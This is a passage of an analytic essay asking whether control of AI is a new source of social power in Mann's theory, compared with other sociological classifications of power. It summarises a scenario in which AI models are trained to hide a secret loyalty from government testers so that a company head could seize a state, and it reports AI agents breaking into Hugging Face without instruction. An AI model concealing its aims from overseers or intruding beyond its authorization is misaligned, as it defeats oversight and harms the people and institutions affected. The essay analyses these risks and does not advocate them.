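| Dependence on operators | A leader and a few crews for an attack | May replace staff in many organizations | Own form |
| Range of uses | Destruction and threats | Most work done on a computer | None by itself |

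Private ownership matters because it means the people who control AI are not state officials. The American government, by contrast, owned the bomb from the start and in 1946 put the whole field under a public Atomic Energy Commission. But the people who control AI do so as managers of firms, so their independence from government doesn't yet show that they hold anything other than economic power.

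Copying makes control of AI easier to lose. A state that steals a warhead has one weapon, but a state that steals a model's weights can run as many copies as its data centers allow. The original owner can't take the weights back, though it may train a better model. If governments could regularly obtain frontier models by theft or legal order, control of AI would do badly on obtainability, as oil does.

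Dependence on operators could matter most, because it bears on the test of own form. Scarry argues that rulers have always needed the consent of the many people who fight for them. The bomb removed that need only for mass killing. A president who can destroy a continent still needs clerks, judges and police officers to govern his own country, and they can refuse or work slowly. If AI systems did most of that work, whoever decided how the systems behave could do without much of this consent, in firms and churches as well as in armies. Mann's four sources have always depended on large numbers of cooperating people.

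That would be a new way of organizing power, but only if the systems did what their controllers wanted. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face although no manager had decided that they should. A ruler who replaced reluctant soldiers with agents like these would no longer have to worry about soldiers refusing orders, but he would have to worry about agents acting without them.

Civilian usefulness and a wide range of uses don't establish whether a technology is a source of social power. A source has to serve many goals, and nuclear weapons don't. AI serves many goals, but so does literacy, which isn't a source.

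## Where does AI fit in Weber's, Runciman's and Giddens's classifications?

The five tests come from Mann's arguments, so a candidate could fail them just because of how he divides power. Mann sorts power by how people organize, while other sociologists sort it by why people obey, by what one person can use to influence another, or by whether someone commands things or people. If control of AI needed a new category in all these schemes, the case for a fifth source would not depend on Mann's. If it needs one in only some of them, part of the disagreement about AI is about how to classify power.

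### Weber on class, status and domination

Max Weber's best-known division, in *Economy and Society* (1922), is between classes, status groups and parties. People belong to the same class if their chances in life depend in the same way on what they can sell in a market, whether goods, land or skills. A status group, such as a nobility, shares a degree of honor and the way of life that goes with it. A party is any association that tries to influence decisions, whether in a state or a social club.

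Heiskala reads Weber's classification as a revision of Marx, who thought the economy ultimately determined law and ideas. Weber replaced Marx's two levels with three spheres, economic, cultural and political, and left it to empirical research to establish which influenced which in a given case. Heiskala credits Mann's later separation of military from political power mostly to the Victorian sociologist Herbert Spencer.

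Control of AI fits easily under class. Shareholders in an AI company own something that others will pay for, and its leading researchers have scarce skills, which Weber counted as a basis of class alongside property. The companies also act as parties when they lobby. But class, status and party describe how power is distributed among people, and Weber needed another concept to explain how those who hold power get others to do what they want.

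Weber distinguished two forms of domination in the broad sense. In the first, people comply out of self-interest. Borrowers accept a large bank's loan conditions because they need the money, although the bank claims no right to their obedience. In the second, someone such as a king or a manager does claim that right. AI developers are mostly in the bank's position toward their customers. A company that builds its product on OpenAI's models follows OpenAI's terms of use because it could otherwise lose access.

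Weber thought a bank's power over its borrowers could gradually turn into authority, for instance when the bank insists on putting its own people on a borrower's board. An AI company that acquired such authority over its customers would be easier to place in Weber's scheme than in Mann's. As Heiskala points out, Mann leaves out many of Weber's institutions of domination and reserves political power for states.

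### Officials who do not own their tools

When people accept someone's right to command, Weber found three grounds for it: law, tradition, and charisma, his term for the exceptional gifts they see in a leader. Modern governments rest mainly on law and work through a staff of officials. In his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, Weber explained how they got this staff. A medieval vassal brought his own horse and armor to war and ran his district at his own expense, so his lord depended on his goodwill. Princes gradually took over the means of war and administration, much as factory owners displaced craftsmen who owned their tools. In the end, no official owned the money he paid out or the building he worked in.

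Officials did keep their expertise. Weber thought that a minister is usually an amateur dealing with trained experts, which gives officials power beyond their formal authority. A model that did the experts' work would take this power from them too, completing the process Weber described. But if the ministry rents the model from a company, the company owns part of the means of administration and can withdraw it, as a vassal could withdraw his horse. In Weber's terms, this would be a partial return to an old form of rule and would need no new category. The comparison is limited because a vassal, unlike a software supplier, also governed a district.

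Weber's three grounds of authority are harder to apply to AI. They are reasons people have for thinking they ought to obey, and he used them to explain why a ruler's staff obeyed him, as well as his subjects. In a 1918 essay, he called bureaucracy a living machine and compared it with the lifeless machines in a factory, because both were products of the human mind that forced people into their service. In these terms, an AI system that assesses tax returns is a lifeless machine doing the work of a bureaucracy. So far as it obeys, it does so because of how its developer trained it, not because it believes the orders are lawful. A fourth ground of authority would not help, because all such grounds are beliefs that subordinates hold.

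### Can Runciman's triad have a fourth member?

The British sociologist W. G. Runciman argued in the second volume of *A Treatise on Social Theory* (1989) that there are three kinds of power: economic, ideological and coercive. In his view, people's place in a society depends on how much control their roles give them over the means of production, persuasion or coercion. He meant the three kinds to be a complete list. It does not include political power as a separate kind, so a government's power consists of control over the means of coercion, usually combined with some control over the means of production and persuasion.

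Other writers identified much the same three kinds of power. Burns notes that many early classifications, including those of Bertrand Russell and the sociologist Amitai Etzioni, distinguished force, payment and persuasion. The title of Ernest Gellner's history of the world, *Plough, Sword and Book*, refers to a similar three.

AI can fall into any of Runciman's three categories, depending on how people use it. A model that writes software for sale is a means of production, one that writes to voters is a means of persuasion, and one that can shut down a hospital's computers until the hospital pays is a means of coercion. These uses don't make AI a fourth kind of power, just as being used for both ploughs and swords doesn't make iron one.

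Runciman's list is complete because someone who wants another person to act can offer or withhold something, change what the person thinks, or threaten harm. A fourth kind of power would have to be another way of getting people to act, and the best candidate is habit. Turchin, who studies the rise and fall of states with mathematical models, counts a boss's orders as a separate kind of power. He argues that most people are used to following routines, including doing what a superior asks, and he thinks this affects daily life more than any other kind of power. But he admits that it rarely occurs in pure form, because an employee who ignores the boss can lose his job. A defender of the three-part list could therefore say that habit only makes it unnecessary for the boss to keep making threats and offers.

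AI adds nothing to this dispute. Warehouse workers obey a scheduling program for the same reasons they obeyed a foreman, whether out of habit, for wages or for fear of dismissal.

Another way to lengthen the list is to add the means of administration, which Weber wrote of along with the means of production and of war. AI would fit naturally under that heading. But files and procedures don't get anyone to act by themselves. They help an organization pay, persuade and threaten more people than it otherwise could. Runciman's three differ in how they get people to act, so adding administration would mix two ways of classifying power.

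A more basic limit of the triad is that it covers only ways of getting people to act. A manager who replaces his clerks with an AI system gets the work done without them, so he loses his power over them but no longer needs it. Dennis Wrong raised a similar problem when he argued that force and some forms of manipulation are not social relations, because they don't involve two self-conscious people dealing with each other. A jailer who locks a cell, for example, doesn't need the prisoner's agreement. If the manager's new independence counts as power, it cannot be a fourth member of Runciman's triad, because it is not a way of getting people to act.

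Runciman's scheme could still describe a change in who holds power. He defined roles by how much control they give over each of the three means, and in most modern societies different roles rank high on each. The head of an AI company might come to rank high on all three because of a single asset, the company's AI. So far, the gain is clearest in economic power.

### Giddens on things and people

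In *The Constitution of Society* (1984), Giddens divides the resources that give people power into allocative resources, which give command over things, and authoritative resources, which give command over people. Allocative resources include raw materials, tools, technology and manufactured goods. Authoritative resources include the ability to organize people's time and movements, their relations with one another and their chances in life.

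Chips, data centers and weights are things, so control of AI is allocative by definition. But controlling them can now produce work that once required commanding people. Suppose a minister runs a benefits office with five hundred caseworkers, and an AI system takes over their decisions. He used to need authority over the caseworkers to have authority over the claimants, but now he needs only control of the system.

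A mill owner who bought power looms also exchanged command over weavers for command over things. But the looms made cloth, whereas the caseworkers made decisions about other people. In the benefits office, a thing therefore gives its owner authority over claimants with far fewer people in between. Giddens's distinction between command over things and command over people still separates a data center from a claimant, but it no longer separates the minister's equipment from his staff.

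The loss of the staff matters in Giddens's theory because he thinks subordinates always have some power. In a passage from the same book, reprinted as *Structuration Theory, Empirical Research and Social Critique*, he calls power "the means of getting things done". He adds that a dialectic of control always operates in struggles over power, in which people in weaker positions also have resources, though the use they can make of them varies greatly. A minister who replaces his caseworkers with a machine no longer has to bargain with them, although the claimants can still appeal, vote or protest.

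Giddens based this argument on human beings, who know a great deal about their circumstances and can usually explain why they act. AI agents can also depart from their instructions, but whether they are agents in this sense is an open question. His scheme can classify them only as people or as equipment.

Giddens also gives information a large role without making it a third resource. Rulers could store grain in a granary, but to store their claims on the people who owed it, they needed records of who owed what. Written lists preserved these claims over long distances and many years. Storage therefore extends command over both things and people, and AI fits well here. A file has no effect until someone reads it and acts on it, but a trained model draws on information from an enormous quantity of text and can also apply it to a case, so it combines the file with part of the clerk's work.

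In a later book, *The Consequences of Modernity* (1990), Giddens named four institutions that distinguish modern societies: capitalism, industrialism, surveillance and military power. He defined industrialism as the use of machines and inanimate energy to produce goods, and treated who owns the machines as a separate question. So at least one major classification separates technology from capital. AI would belong partly under industrialism and partly under surveillance, both of which predate computers.

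### Heiskala's six sources

Another way to accommodate AI is to lengthen Mann's list. *The evolution of the sources of social power, and some extensions* (Heiskala, 2016) expands it to six sources: natural, artefactual, cultural, economic, military and political. Natural power comes from conditions that people did not make, such as the river valleys where most early civilizations arose. Artefactual power covers tools, technologies and infrastructure, together with science as an institution. A model and the data center that runs it are artefacts, so this list already covers AI.

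Heiskala starts from Schroeder's suggestion that science might be a modern structure of its own, alongside the market and the state. Mann rejects this. He admits he should have paid more attention to science, but argues that scientists seek knowledge and seldom try to command anyone. In his view, their work increases what groups can do together, and they put it at the service of those who hold the other sources of power.

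Heiskala replies that artefacts do favor some people over others. Roads and the internet greatly benefit people who have cars and computers and leave the rest behind, and walls such as the one in Berlin keep people out. The wall is the weakest of these examples. It stopped people because a government had ordered armed guards to stand behind it, which in Mann's terms is political and military power. Even with roads and the internet, unequal gains don't show that anyone is using them to give orders.

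Mann would also object that every source needs a group of people to organize it, as priests organize a religion. Heiskala answers that artefacts have a power of their own because together they have many unintended consequences. He mentions contraceptives and infant formula, which helped loosen the link between women's biology and their place in society. He offers the longer list for cases where it works better than Mann's model, not as a replacement for it.

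On this answer, control of AI fits poorly under artefactual power, which covers the effects that technology has without anyone deciding on them, whereas control of AI is the ability to decide. The July attack on Hugging Face would be a good example of artefactual power, but OpenAI's decision to end Cursor's access would not. Heiskala's category is also so broad that it includes hammers, highways and frontier models. Putting AI in it shows only that AI is a technology, and leaves open whether the people who control AI hold a new kind of power.

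### Is deferring to a machine a fifth motive?

In *Power and Leadership*, Bar-Yam (2018) defines power as the transfer of decisions about a person's actions from that person to someone else, and asks what could motivate people to hand over those decisions. He claims that these motives lead to the same four types, although Mann thought that lists of basic human drives were of little use to a theory of power.

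The derivation begins with someone who chooses among actions by weighing their harms and benefits. A leader can make some choices worse for him by threatening him, which is military power, or make others better by paying him, which is economic power. A leader can also change how he values the results, which is ideological power. The remaining possibility is that he expects to do better because someone else is in charge. Hunters can kill a large animal together that none of them could kill alone, so each has a reason to accept a leader. Bar-Yam calls this political power.

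These four types have the same names as Mann's but different boundaries. In Bar-Yam's scheme, police officers hold military power because they act through threats, while in Mann's they belong mainly with the state. The leader of a hunting party also has political power in Bar-Yam's scheme even if no state exists, which Mann's definition rules out. The derivation shows that dividing power by motives also produces four types, but because these types differ from Mann's, it gives his little independent support.

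Suppose a patient asks an AI model whether to take a drug and does what it advises. Nobody has threatened or paid her, and she still wants to get well. If the model gives reasons that convince her, it has changed her estimate of the results, and the case is close to ideological power, under which Bar-Yam also places teachers and reporters. If she follows the advice without weighing it, she has handed over the decision because she expects to do better that way. This is political power by Bar-Yam's formal definition, but his explanation of it doesn't fit her, since she isn't part of a group that needs a leader. She follows the advice because she thinks the model knows more than she does.

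One could call this a fifth motive, but not a new one, since people have long deferred to doctors, lawyers and ship's pilots. The psychologists John French and Bertram Raven listed expertise as a separate basis of power in 1959, alongside reward, coercion, legitimacy and personal attraction. Some four-part schemes already have room for it. Scott (2020) lists the American sociologist Talcott Parsons's four mechanisms of control as inducement, coercion, persuasion and the activation of value commitments. A doctor's advice would count as persuasion, because it changes what a patient believes about a drug without changing her values.

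AI could change who benefits from the deference. When a million patients trust their own doctors, no single person gains much power, because the doctors disagree and answer to different employers. If those patients all trusted the same model, its developer could influence all of them by changing how it trains the model. Wrong observes that manipulation can occur even when its targets don't know that the manipulator exists, and patients who get slanted advice may know nothing about the people who slanted it. The Catholic Church once had a similar reach through its catechism, though anyone who could read could check what the catechism taught.

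Developers have this power only to the extent that they decide what advice their models give. Much of the advice a model gives a patient comes from medical texts that its developer collected but did not write, and a doctor who had read the same texts might give her the same advice. Patients who defer to a model therefore give its developer power when the developer could change the advice and they would still follow it.

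### The schemes compared

AI fits into the schemes that sort power by what people own or use. It is harder to fit into Weber's account of authority and Giddens's division, because both assume that a ruler needs other people to do his work.

| Scheme | How it divides power | Where control of AI falls | Is a new category needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weber: class, status and party | By market position, honor and organized influence | Mainly class, through property and skills | No |
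| Weber: domination | By why people comply | Interest, in the case of customers | No, but the grounds of authority don't apply to AI systems that replace staff |
| Runciman | By the means of getting others to act | All three kinds, depending on use | No, and a fourth would need a different principle |
| Giddens | By command over things or over people | Things, though it can produce work that once took authority over staff | No, but the line is less clear |
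| Heiskala | By adding nature and artefacts to Mann's list | Artefactual power | He has added one, but it covers all technology |
| Bar-Yam | By motives for handing over decisions | Political or ideological power, when people defer to a model | Only if trust in superior knowledge counts as a separate motive |

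## What is the case for a fifth source?

Weber and Giddens both assume that a ruler needs other people to do his work, and the case for a fifth source begins with the same assumption. Several writers on the risks of AI have defended parts of the case, mostly without Mann's theory in mind, and the parts combine into one argument:

1. Ideological, economic, military and political power all depend on people whose cooperation the powerful have to win.
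2. Sufficiently capable AI can supply work, judgment, persuasion and force without that cooperation.
3. The people who control such AI can therefore enter any of the four kinds of power from outside, without first winning over those who run it.
4. A way of getting things done that doesn't rely on the other four sources is an organizational means of its own, so control of such AI is a fifth source.

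The argument is about "sufficiently capable" AI, so its prediction could be correct even if no existing system is capable enough. Evidence about today's AI shows only how much of the second premise is already true.

### Why the powerful need cooperation

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't run without human labor and thought. They suspect that this dependence matters more, though it is hard to notice because it has never been absent. In the United States, for example, about 60 percent of national output has gone to labor for over a century. Following the sociologist Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues also argue that states' need for taxpayers, soldiers and officials pushed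 governments to build schools and extend political rights.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that the same holds for dictators. A dictator needs soldiers who will shoot and civil servants who will process his orders, and some of them may refuse. In one of the paper's examples, which comes from a democracy, Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general in 1973 to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy both left office rather than obey. The next official in line carried out the order, but the public outcry forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor.

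Rulers can force slaves and conscripts to cooperate, but they need guards to do it, and the guards need a reason to stay loyal. David Hume made this point in 1741, when he wrote that a Roman emperor might drive his subjects like animals but had to lead his own guards by their opinion.

The best evidence for the first premise comes from rentier states, whose governments live on oil revenue rather than taxes and tend to be more independent of their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues treat these states as a warning. Drago and Laine (2025) base their whole case in *The Intelligence Curse* on the comparison, arguing that companies and governments earning most of their income from AI would have little reason to invest in ordinary people, who would no longer produce that income.

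The comparison supports the claim that dependence restrains rulers, but it doesn't support a fifth source. Oil also makes rulers less dependent on their people, and it is part of economic power. A ruler with an oilfield can ignore his taxpayers, but he still has to spend the money on soldiers, clerks and engineers. The case for a fifth source depends on AI removing his need for those people too.

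### How much can AI already do without people?

Researchers have measured persuasion most carefully. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations in all. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text message with an AI system or a human persuader. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

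Some of the human persuaders were the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants. Others were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had voted on which positions to argue and prepared for about eight hours each. The top four in each of these groups won prizes of up to £1,000. Relative to the control group, AI moved opinion by about 13 points, compared with 8.3 for elite debaters, 7.2 for top tournament performers, 6.9 for professional canvassers and 4.7 for ordinary online workers.

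Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters study the system that had beaten them. The debaters could practice against it and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. This narrowed the gap from 6.0 points to 4.1. A debater's message averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to write, whereas the AI produced 294 words in under a second. The AI and the coached debaters did equally well only when the researchers held the AI to human length and speed. At full speed, the AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with 12 when slowed down. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

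This result supports the second premise more directly than evidence that AI is more eloquent than people would. A campaign that wants to make 37 claims to each of a million voters would normally need thousands of people to make them, and some would refuse to repeat claims they thought false. Hackenburg and colleagues expect that rich organizations could use AI to replace their professional persuaders in text campaigns.

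In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either an AI or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

The effects faded, however. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers contacted the participants again, and 2,782 of them rated their opinions. Among this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The participants were also paid volunteers who agreed to talk for some time with a stranger, which most voters would not do.

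The experiments show that AI can do a persuader's job, but they are weak evidence that it can be turned into ideological power in Mann's sense. Medieval Christendom, for example, gave people a shared sense of meaning and kept it up by ritual over centuries. A company would need to reach the same people again and again to have similar influence. Consulting the same chatbot every day comes closer to this than having one conversation about immigration.

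Evidence about economic power is plentiful but does less to show whether control of AI is a fifth source. Businesses pay developers for AI models as they would for any useful product, and investors' money bought the compute that made the models possible. A developer's revenue is therefore evidence of economic power growing in the usual way. Davidson and colleagues estimate that about half of world output, roughly $50 trillion a year, pays for human labor, and they think AI could eventually take a similar share. That would be an enormous shift of income from workers to owners, but such shifts are already part of economic power.

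The July attack on Hugging Face is the best evidence on force. Breaking into a company's systems usually takes skilled people who agree to do it, but OpenAI's agents did it without them. The agents also acted without direction from OpenAI's managers, so the attack shows that AI can do hostile work but not that anyone could direct it. And hacking counts as military power in Mann's sense only when it kills people or serves those who do.

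### Entering from outside

Money already gives access to the other kinds of power, but the soldiers, journalists and politicians a merchant pays can all desert him. If AI removed that risk, its controllers would have reliable access to those kinds of power, which money has never provided.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which advanced AI could help a small group seize a state. In the first, a president or general replaces soldiers and officials with systems that obey him personally. In the second, only a few people can use systems that outperform human experts at designing weapons, planning or hacking. Either could seriously endanger a democracy without involving a fifth source. The president in the first case already holds political power, and AI makes him less dependent on the people beneath him. The people in the second case might also be officials.

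The third way, which Davidson and colleagues call secret loyalty, fits the argument better. Suppose the head of an AI company has replaced most of his researchers with AI systems that obey him. He tells them to train the next generation to serve him secretly while appearing to follow the law. That generation trains its successor in the same way. The government tests these later models, finds nothing wrong and puts them in charge of military robots. The company's head, who holds no public office and has never paid or recruited a soldier, could then order the robots to seize the capital.

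This man would be like a mercenary captain whose troops turn on the city that hired them, except that the city wouldn't know he was their captain. He would control the robots because of the way he trained them. He would have used the company's money to gain that control, but nobody could take his army from him by outbidding him or winning a court case.

The scenario depends on conditions that don't yet exist. Researchers have trained models to conceal their aims, but Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that such deception was basic and easy to discover. They thought it would be very hard to put a secret loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing. All three of their scenarios require AI far more capable than the systems of that time, and the secret loyalty scenario also requires governments to give AI control of weapons. AI has improved a great deal since then, but no government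 has yet replaced its army with AI.

Even the company's head depends on others for access, since his robots reach the capital only because a defense ministry bought them. Persuasive AI also needs access to an audience, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that online platforms can restrict that access through identity checks. Control of AI would give its holders an unusual advantage in the other kinds of power, but the people who control those could still keep them out if they knew what was coming.

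### What is missing for political power

Political power is the hardest of the four to gain through control of AI. No AI developer has made a rule that binds everyone in a territory. Developers decide what their models will refuse to do, which can affect users in many countries at once. But a user who dislikes those decisions can switch to another model, whereas a citizen who dislikes a tax has to pay it or emigrate.

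Governments have already let algorithms make some of their decisions. In 2020, when the pandemic cancelled school exams in Britain, the government used an algorithm to assign students' grades. It marked down students from disadvantaged schools, and after a public outcry ministers returned to the teachers' assessments. For a few days the algorithm had decided who could go to which university, but nobody gained political power by controlling it. Schools and universities accepted its results because ministers had told them to, and stopped when ministers changed their minds.

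A developer might also gain power through persuasion, by influencing voters and through them a government. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues don't show this, because they measured opinions about policies, not votes or laws. But they do give a reason to think developers might matter more than the campaigns that use their models. If every party in an election has the same AI, no party gains an advantage from it, but the developer could still influence the result by deciding which positions the model will argue for.

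What is missing is a government decision that changed because a developer had altered how its model behaved, without any lobbying, payment or threat.

### A new source or a new actor?

Kulveit and colleagues accept something like the first two premises but reach a different conclusion. In their scenario, humans in general lose influence, possibly including the owners of AI companies, because the economy becomes too fast and complicated for any person to direct. Nobody needs to plan this, and it can happen even if every AI system does what it is told. Firms replace workers because their competitors do, governments automate because their rivals do, and people find AI companions more patient than their friends.

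That world would have no fifth source of social power in the sense used here, since no group of people would be in control. Their work therefore supports the case for a fifth source only if the process stops at a point where AI has replaced most workers but some people still decide what it does.

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) goes further and treats some AI systems as actors in their own right. It describes society as a balance between people, the state and enterprises, and adds AI as a fourth actor. Each actor can use five kinds of power, a list that draws partly on Mann's first volume. Economic, physical and authoritative power resemble Mann's economic, military and political sources. The other two, epistemic power over what counts as fact and narrative power over how people interpret it, fall under his ideological source.

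This thesis resembles the claim that AI is a fifth source, but it adds an actor, not a kind of power. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues use a grid with a row for each kind of power and a column for each actor. They give AI a new column, whereas a fifth source would need a new row. The two claims also differ on who is powerful. In *The Digital Gorilla* it is the system, and in the argument for a fifth source it is the people who decide how the system behaves.

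Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues count something as an actor if others have to adjust to what it does, treat its outputs as decisions and can't easily get around it. They don't claim that AI is conscious or deserves legal rights. When a fraud-detection system flags a payment and the bank freezes the account, they see the bank responding to another actor. The test seems too broad, because speed cameras would pass it. Motorists adjust to the cameras, have to respond to the fines and can't easily avoid them, but the cameras enforce a limit that the government chose. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues could reply that nobody fully understands how a large AI model reaches its results, and that organizations come to depend on it so heavily that removing it is very disruptive. Both points are fair, but many banks' accounting software is also hard to supervise and replace, and that doesn't make it an actor.

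Their discussion of legitimacy weakens their case further. They argue that people accept an AI system's decisions because they trust the institutions that use it, so the system can't repair its own reputation after a failure, as with the British exam grades. But if a minister can withdraw an actor's authority, that actor looks more like an official than a fourth center of power.

### Is training an organizational means?

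The final premise is that control of AI organizes something in a way the other sources don't. The best candidate is training. Employers pay workers and generals command soldiers, but both have to deal with people who arrive with their own wants and loyalties. An AI developer shapes the system's behavior before it starts work, then runs as many copies as the available compute allows.

Churches and armies also train people, but a recruit arrives with a family, a home town and perhaps a religion, any of which may eventually lead him to disobey. A model has no such ties, though its obedience isn't guaranteed, because it picks up habits from the human writing it learns from and training can produce behavior the developer didn't want.

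Training, however, organizes software, whereas Mann's sources organize people. People meet AI as customers, voters, claimants or enemies, and its controllers still influence them with prices, arguments, rules or threats. Training is therefore a new way to get work done but not, so far, a new way to get people to comply. Whether it counts as an organizational means depends on whether needing fewer people can be a source of power. Mann's definition of power suggests that it can't, but a ruler who doesn't need his subjects' help can make them do far more than one who does.

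### Whose cooperation would the controllers still need?

The second premise is the weakest, because the companies that make AI depend on many people who could refuse to help them. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. The board had the legal right to do so, but its control of the company depended on whether the staff would keep working. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days.

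Suppliers have a similar hold over developers. A developer can't train a frontier model without advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of them. Governments can also interrupt the supply. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China because it considers them important to national power. It could do this because it had ordinary political power over the companies that design the chips and the machines that make them.

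Davidson and colleagues would answer that AI could eventually replace these people as well. They assume AI that can run robots capable of manual work, so the chip factories and power stations could in principle operate without human staff. But each group keeps its leverage until AI can replace it. The controllers would need engineers to automate engineering, factory workers to build the robots that take over the factories, and a government that allowed all this.

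People who see this coming may use their leverage while they have it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes Kulveit and colleagues for leaving out such conflict. He points out that every feedback loop in their scenario speeds up the loss of human influence. He thinks people's interpretations of AI will affect what happens as much as its capabilities, and that organized opposition could delay or reverse its spread. Hollywood screenwriters, for example, went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract that bars studios from requiring them to use AI.

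Kulveit and colleagues think competition will defeat such resistance, since firms and countries that refuse to automate will lose to those that automate. The screenwriters' success doesn't settle this, because studios in 2023 could not yet make good films without them, and the same strike would put less pressure on a studio that could. The dispute is therefore partly about timing. The controllers of AI will have to bargain with people who act while their work is still needed, but people will lose their strongest leverage once it isn't.

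A weaker second premise is easier to defend. AI could greatly reduce the number of people whose cooperation a ruler needs, though not to zero. Nuclear weapons did this for mass killing and remained a form of military power. AI could do it in offices, factories, newsrooms and armies at once, but its controllers would then depend heavily on the few people they still needed, such as chipmakers, senior engineers and the officials who license data centers.

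## What is the case that AI is only a technique?

People who think AI is only a technique would say that its controllers need the cooperation of many more groups than the chipmakers and engineers who can produce a frontier model. The model changes little until banks, hospitals, ministries and armies work out how to use it, and these organizations then gain more of the kind of power they already had. A bank that uses AI may lend more profitably and an army may aim better, but the bank's power is still economic and the army's is still military.

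People who hold this view can still think AI is important. They usually compare it with electricity or writing, which changed almost everything people do without becoming a source of power in Mann's sense.

### General-purpose technologies

In *General purpose technologies: 'Engines of growth'?* (1995), the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg defined a general-purpose technology as one that many industries use, that keeps improving for a long time, and that makes invention more productive in those industries. The electric motor is an example. Factory owners gained little by replacing one large steam engine with one large motor. They gained much more when they gave each machine its own motor and could lay out the factory to suit the work, instead of lining up the machines along a drive shaft. This change took decades. The economic historian Paul David found that electric motors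 supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical drive in American factories in 1899, and needed roughly twenty more years to reach half.

In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, the makers and users of such a technology gain from each other's inventions. Neither side can collect the full value of what it does for the other, so both invest less than would be best for everyone. This matters for power because the maker depends on users it can't command. A motor company could raise its prices or refuse to sell, but it couldn't make a mill owner think of a better layout.

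AI fits Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's definition of a general-purpose technology well. But they wanted to explain economic growth, and their definition doesn't cover who obeys whom. A technology could meet it and still give its controllers a separate kind of power.

### Literacy, steam and science in Mann's history

Mann asks who obeys whom, and his history includes many techniques that he never counts as sources of social power. In his 2012 preface, he writes that innovations such as literacy, coinage and fossil fuel almost never disappear once people adopt them, so collective power has grown, though unsteadily, throughout history. His 1984 article on the state lists literacy and coinage among the techniques that helped rulers control distant provinces. He adds that groups outside the state used these techniques too, so a new technique doesn't by itself make rulers stronger than the people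 they govern.

Steam power spread in the same way. Newcomen built his first engine in 1713, Watt began tinkering with it in 1763, and hundreds of other designers made small improvements over 150 years. On Schroeder's reading of Mann, industry greatly increased what the existing sources of power could do, especially the state, but did not fundamentally change who had power over whom. Marxists would object that factories changed power relations by creating a new working class, but they would attribute that change to the economic power of factory owners rather than to control of steam.

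Science is a closer precedent for AI, because scientists have their own institutions and rules. Mann calls his neglect of the scientific revolution a minor fault in his explanation of Europe's rise, since science depended on support from market incentives, states and armies competing for technical advantage, and religious thinkers who saw science as the discovery of God's laws. AI depends on similar support. Investors pay for the data centers, governments treat AI as a matter of national rivalry, and some founders believe they are building the most important thing in history.

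Mann leaves science out of his sources of power partly because it depends on support from the others. The same reasoning would rule out the state, which on his account grew out of the other three sources, so it can't show that science, or AI, is only a technique. His other reason, that scientists seldom try to command anyone, is stronger. But it applies less well to AI developers, who decide who may use their systems and for what.

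The technique view also doesn't require technology to be a passive tool. *Rethinking Science, Technology, and Social Change* (Schroeder, 2007) defends technological determinism, the position that technology shapes society more than society shapes technology. Someone could accept this about AI and still deny that it is a source of power, because causing social change is different from organizing people to reach a goal.

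### Capability is not power

The best-known version of the argument about AI comes from the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a normal technology can have enormous effects. They reject the idea that AI will determine its own future.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on separating capability, what a system can do, from power, what it can bring about in the world. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they say that vague talk of "intelligence" and "superintelligence" has confused the two. The blogger dkalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, says the disagreement is over this distinction. People who expect superintelligence assume that a more capable model is a more powerful one, while Narayanan and Kapoor think that has to be argued for.

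Narayanan and Kapoor describe four stages between a new capability and its effects. A developer trains a model, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organizations and laws change to take advantage of them. Each stage has its own speed limit, and a better model does little to speed up the last one. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) gives the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology although the harm from the delay is obvious. They also find that AI often speeds up work that wasn't a bottleneck, because earlier technologies had already made it fast. They think competition in law can turn higher productivity into an arms race that benefits nobody else.

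Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend a growing share of their working time directing and checking AI. If they are right, the powerful will still need many people who can refuse, slow down or leave, which contradicts the second premise of the case for a fifth source. They also argue that many limits on an AI system lie outside it, in liability law or professional rules, so the system can't escape them by improving its own design.

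One of their forecasts now looks doubtful. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In the donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI did much better than professional canvassers. The experiment is an imperfect test of the forecast, since the sums were pennies and donors may have been glad to give.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems learn to improve themselves. They also call it a prescription as much as a prediction, because they think the external limits should exist. Their thesis therefore can't guarantee that AI will remain a technique. A government could, for example, remove one of the limits they rely on by letting a developer's system decide welfare claims with no appeal.

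### Who gains when a technology spreads?

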